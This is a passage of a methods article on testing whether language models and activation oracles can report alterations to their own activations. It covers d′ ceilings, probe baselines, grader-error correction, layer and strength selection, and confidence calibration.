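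Two further checks help explain the null result. For the first, Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, then tested it on 100 new alterations and 100 sham trials. The model made no mistakes, which gives a d′ of 5.15, the highest score possible with 100 trials of each kind. The score has a ceiling because d′ is calculated with Φ⁻¹, which is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the usual correction moves each rate by half a trial. The true error rates could still be near 3%, but the test can evidently detect a model that reports alterations.

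Ferrara also trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen and Mistral. The probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, respectively, on 48 held-out examples, and probes on later layers made no errors. To measure what chance could produce, Ferrara retrained each probe 200 times with shuffled labels. About one in twenty of those probes reached 62.5% accuracy, so that score on so few examples would not have been convincing evidence that a probe could distinguish the runs.

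Matching the impact of the random vector to that of the targeted alteration was harder. In Qwen2.5-7B, the random vector changed the next-word probabilities by 0.231 and the targeted alteration changed them by 0.234. In Mistral, the random vector had too large an effect, 0.080 compared with 0.057. The other six models were tested with random vectors of a fixed length that were not matched for effect. Only one of the eight models therefore had the control that distinguishes this study from earlier ones.

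Phi-4 reported a change in 58.0% of runs with a random vector and 29.5% of runs with the targeted alteration. Ferrara takes such gaps as a sign that reports respond to disturbance and not to the particular thing altered. But Phi-4 said "yes" about as often in sham runs as after the targeted alteration, and more often with random vectors than in either. It therefore seems to notice some alterations, which the main comparison doesn't include.

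Unreadable answers are another difficulty. In a broader set of trials, the scoring program couldn't read 14.4% of answers from altered runs and 11.1% of those from sham runs. Dropping these answers gave a d′ of 0.022, while treating them as no report of a change gave −0.061. Using only the trials with readable answers, Ferrara calculates that any advantage over guessing is smaller than 0.15 percentage points of AUC, a limit that is tight partly because the models' answers hardly varied. A researcher testing sentiment should handle unreadable answers both ways and report both results.

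The study also shows how d′ can mislead when one answer is rare. One group of 192 pairs had a d′ of 0.232 but an AUC of only 0.5026. A single "yes" in the altered runs, with none in the sham runs, would produce both numbers.

Ferrara concludes that current open models can't introspect on alterations of this kind. This conclusion is reasonable for the models and alterations in the study, but it doesn't extend to all open models or to concept injection. The main trials changed activations by, for example, zeroing or scaling them, without adding a concept that a model could name. Gemma-3-27B, which is larger than any model Ferrara tested, detected many injected concepts under strict controls.

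A model's stated confidence may also be more informative than its written answer. Qwen2.5-7B always denied a change, but its average stated confidence was 0.620 in altered runs and 0.858 in sham runs. Stated confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUC of 0.647.

### Scoring descriptions in free text

An answer like "The text expresses an emotional reaction" is true of both positive and negative passages, so it shouldn't count as reading sentiment. Vague answers are common. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that a Claude Opus model rated 49.4% of an oracle's answers vague or generic, in a test with 77 probes on 33 varied problems. Researchers should count such answers as misses rather than drop them. If 50 of 100 answers are vague and 15 of the rest are right, the hit rate is 15%, but dropping the vague answers would raise it to 30%.

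A score that penalises only false claims would encourage vagueness. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues found that their new questions made the oracle more specific, but at first also increased the number of false details that graders counted. They suggest a "swap test", which checks whether the answer changes when the activations come from a meaningfully different context. For sentiment, a grader could try to tell from the description alone whether the researcher had added the positive or the negative vector, which a vague description would not reveal.

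Graders make mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of descriptions that really say "positive", but also wrongly accepts 5% of the others. If the true rate is θ, the grader will report

0.9θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

The hypothetical hit rate of 20% becomes 22%, and the false-alarm rate of 1% becomes 5.85%. This reduces d′ from 1.48 to about 0.80, although the verbaliser hasn't changed. The researcher can recover the true rate by subtracting 0.05 from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.85.

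The grader's two error rates have to be estimated from examples that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. In one case with a much worse grader, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

The correction above also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes in every condition. A grader who knows which passages the researcher steered may grade their descriptions more generously, which can produce a positive d′ even without real detection. The researcher should therefore shuffle all the descriptions and hide their conditions from the grader. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had people check 307 answers without knowing the conditions. They measured agreement with these human checks using kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two language-model graders scored 0.93 and 0.95, while an automatic measure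 of similarity in meaning was more lenient and scored 0.65.

### Choosing the layer and strength

A failure at one layer is weak evidence of a general inability, because accuracy can vary greatly between layers. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle on Qwen3.6-27B was 6% accurate with activations from halfway through the model and 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered by adding a vector. It was right 37.7% of the time when they added the vector after layer 6 and 89.6% when they added it after layer 0.

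Trying many settings creates the opposite risk. Suppose the true hit rate is 10% for each of 35 combinations of layer and strength, and the researcher tests each on 50 passages. The best combination will more likely than not score at least 20% by luck.

To avoid this, the researcher can choose the layer, strength and wording using only 100 of the neutral passages and some of the reviews, then calculate the final result from the remaining texts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose from 35 combinations of settings this way. Gemma detected and correctly named 38% of the 50 concepts they used to choose the settings, and 33% of 100 other concepts.

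Testing on separate data doesn't help if the researcher has already removed the hard cases. Zou and colleagues tested new tokens and concepts, but they had first kept only the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately in earlier trials. Their results therefore describe concepts that are relatively easy to detect. The equivalent mistake for sentiment would be to keep only the passages on which steering had worked well.

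### When to trust an individual answer

Even a verbaliser that passes these tests will get some answers wrong, so a user needs to know which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples per method for each of four oracles. In the table, the AUC measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an oracle that is always 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

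| Source of the confidence | AUC across the four oracles | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the probabilities of the 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" for confidence | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

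A fixed list of answers helps with confidence as well as accuracy. For sentiment, the list must include "neutral". Otherwise the verbaliser has to report a tone even for text that has none, such as a bus timetable.

When the answer has to be free text, Bauer and colleagues recommend consensus sampling. They asked an oracle for each secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Without this filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. With it, 19.4% of the items kept an answer, and 94.3% of those answers were right. The filter also discarded most of the correct answers, since only about 18% of all items ended up with one.

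Consensus may protect less well against false detections of sentiment than of secret words. With 20 possible secret words, an oracle that always gives the same word is right only 5% of the time, so agreement usually means that the activation has influenced the answer. But a verbaliser that always answers "positive" is perfectly consistent and is correct on about half of a balanced set of reviews. The researcher should apply the consensus filter to the unsteered passages and the impact-matched vectors as well, and count the false alarms that remain.
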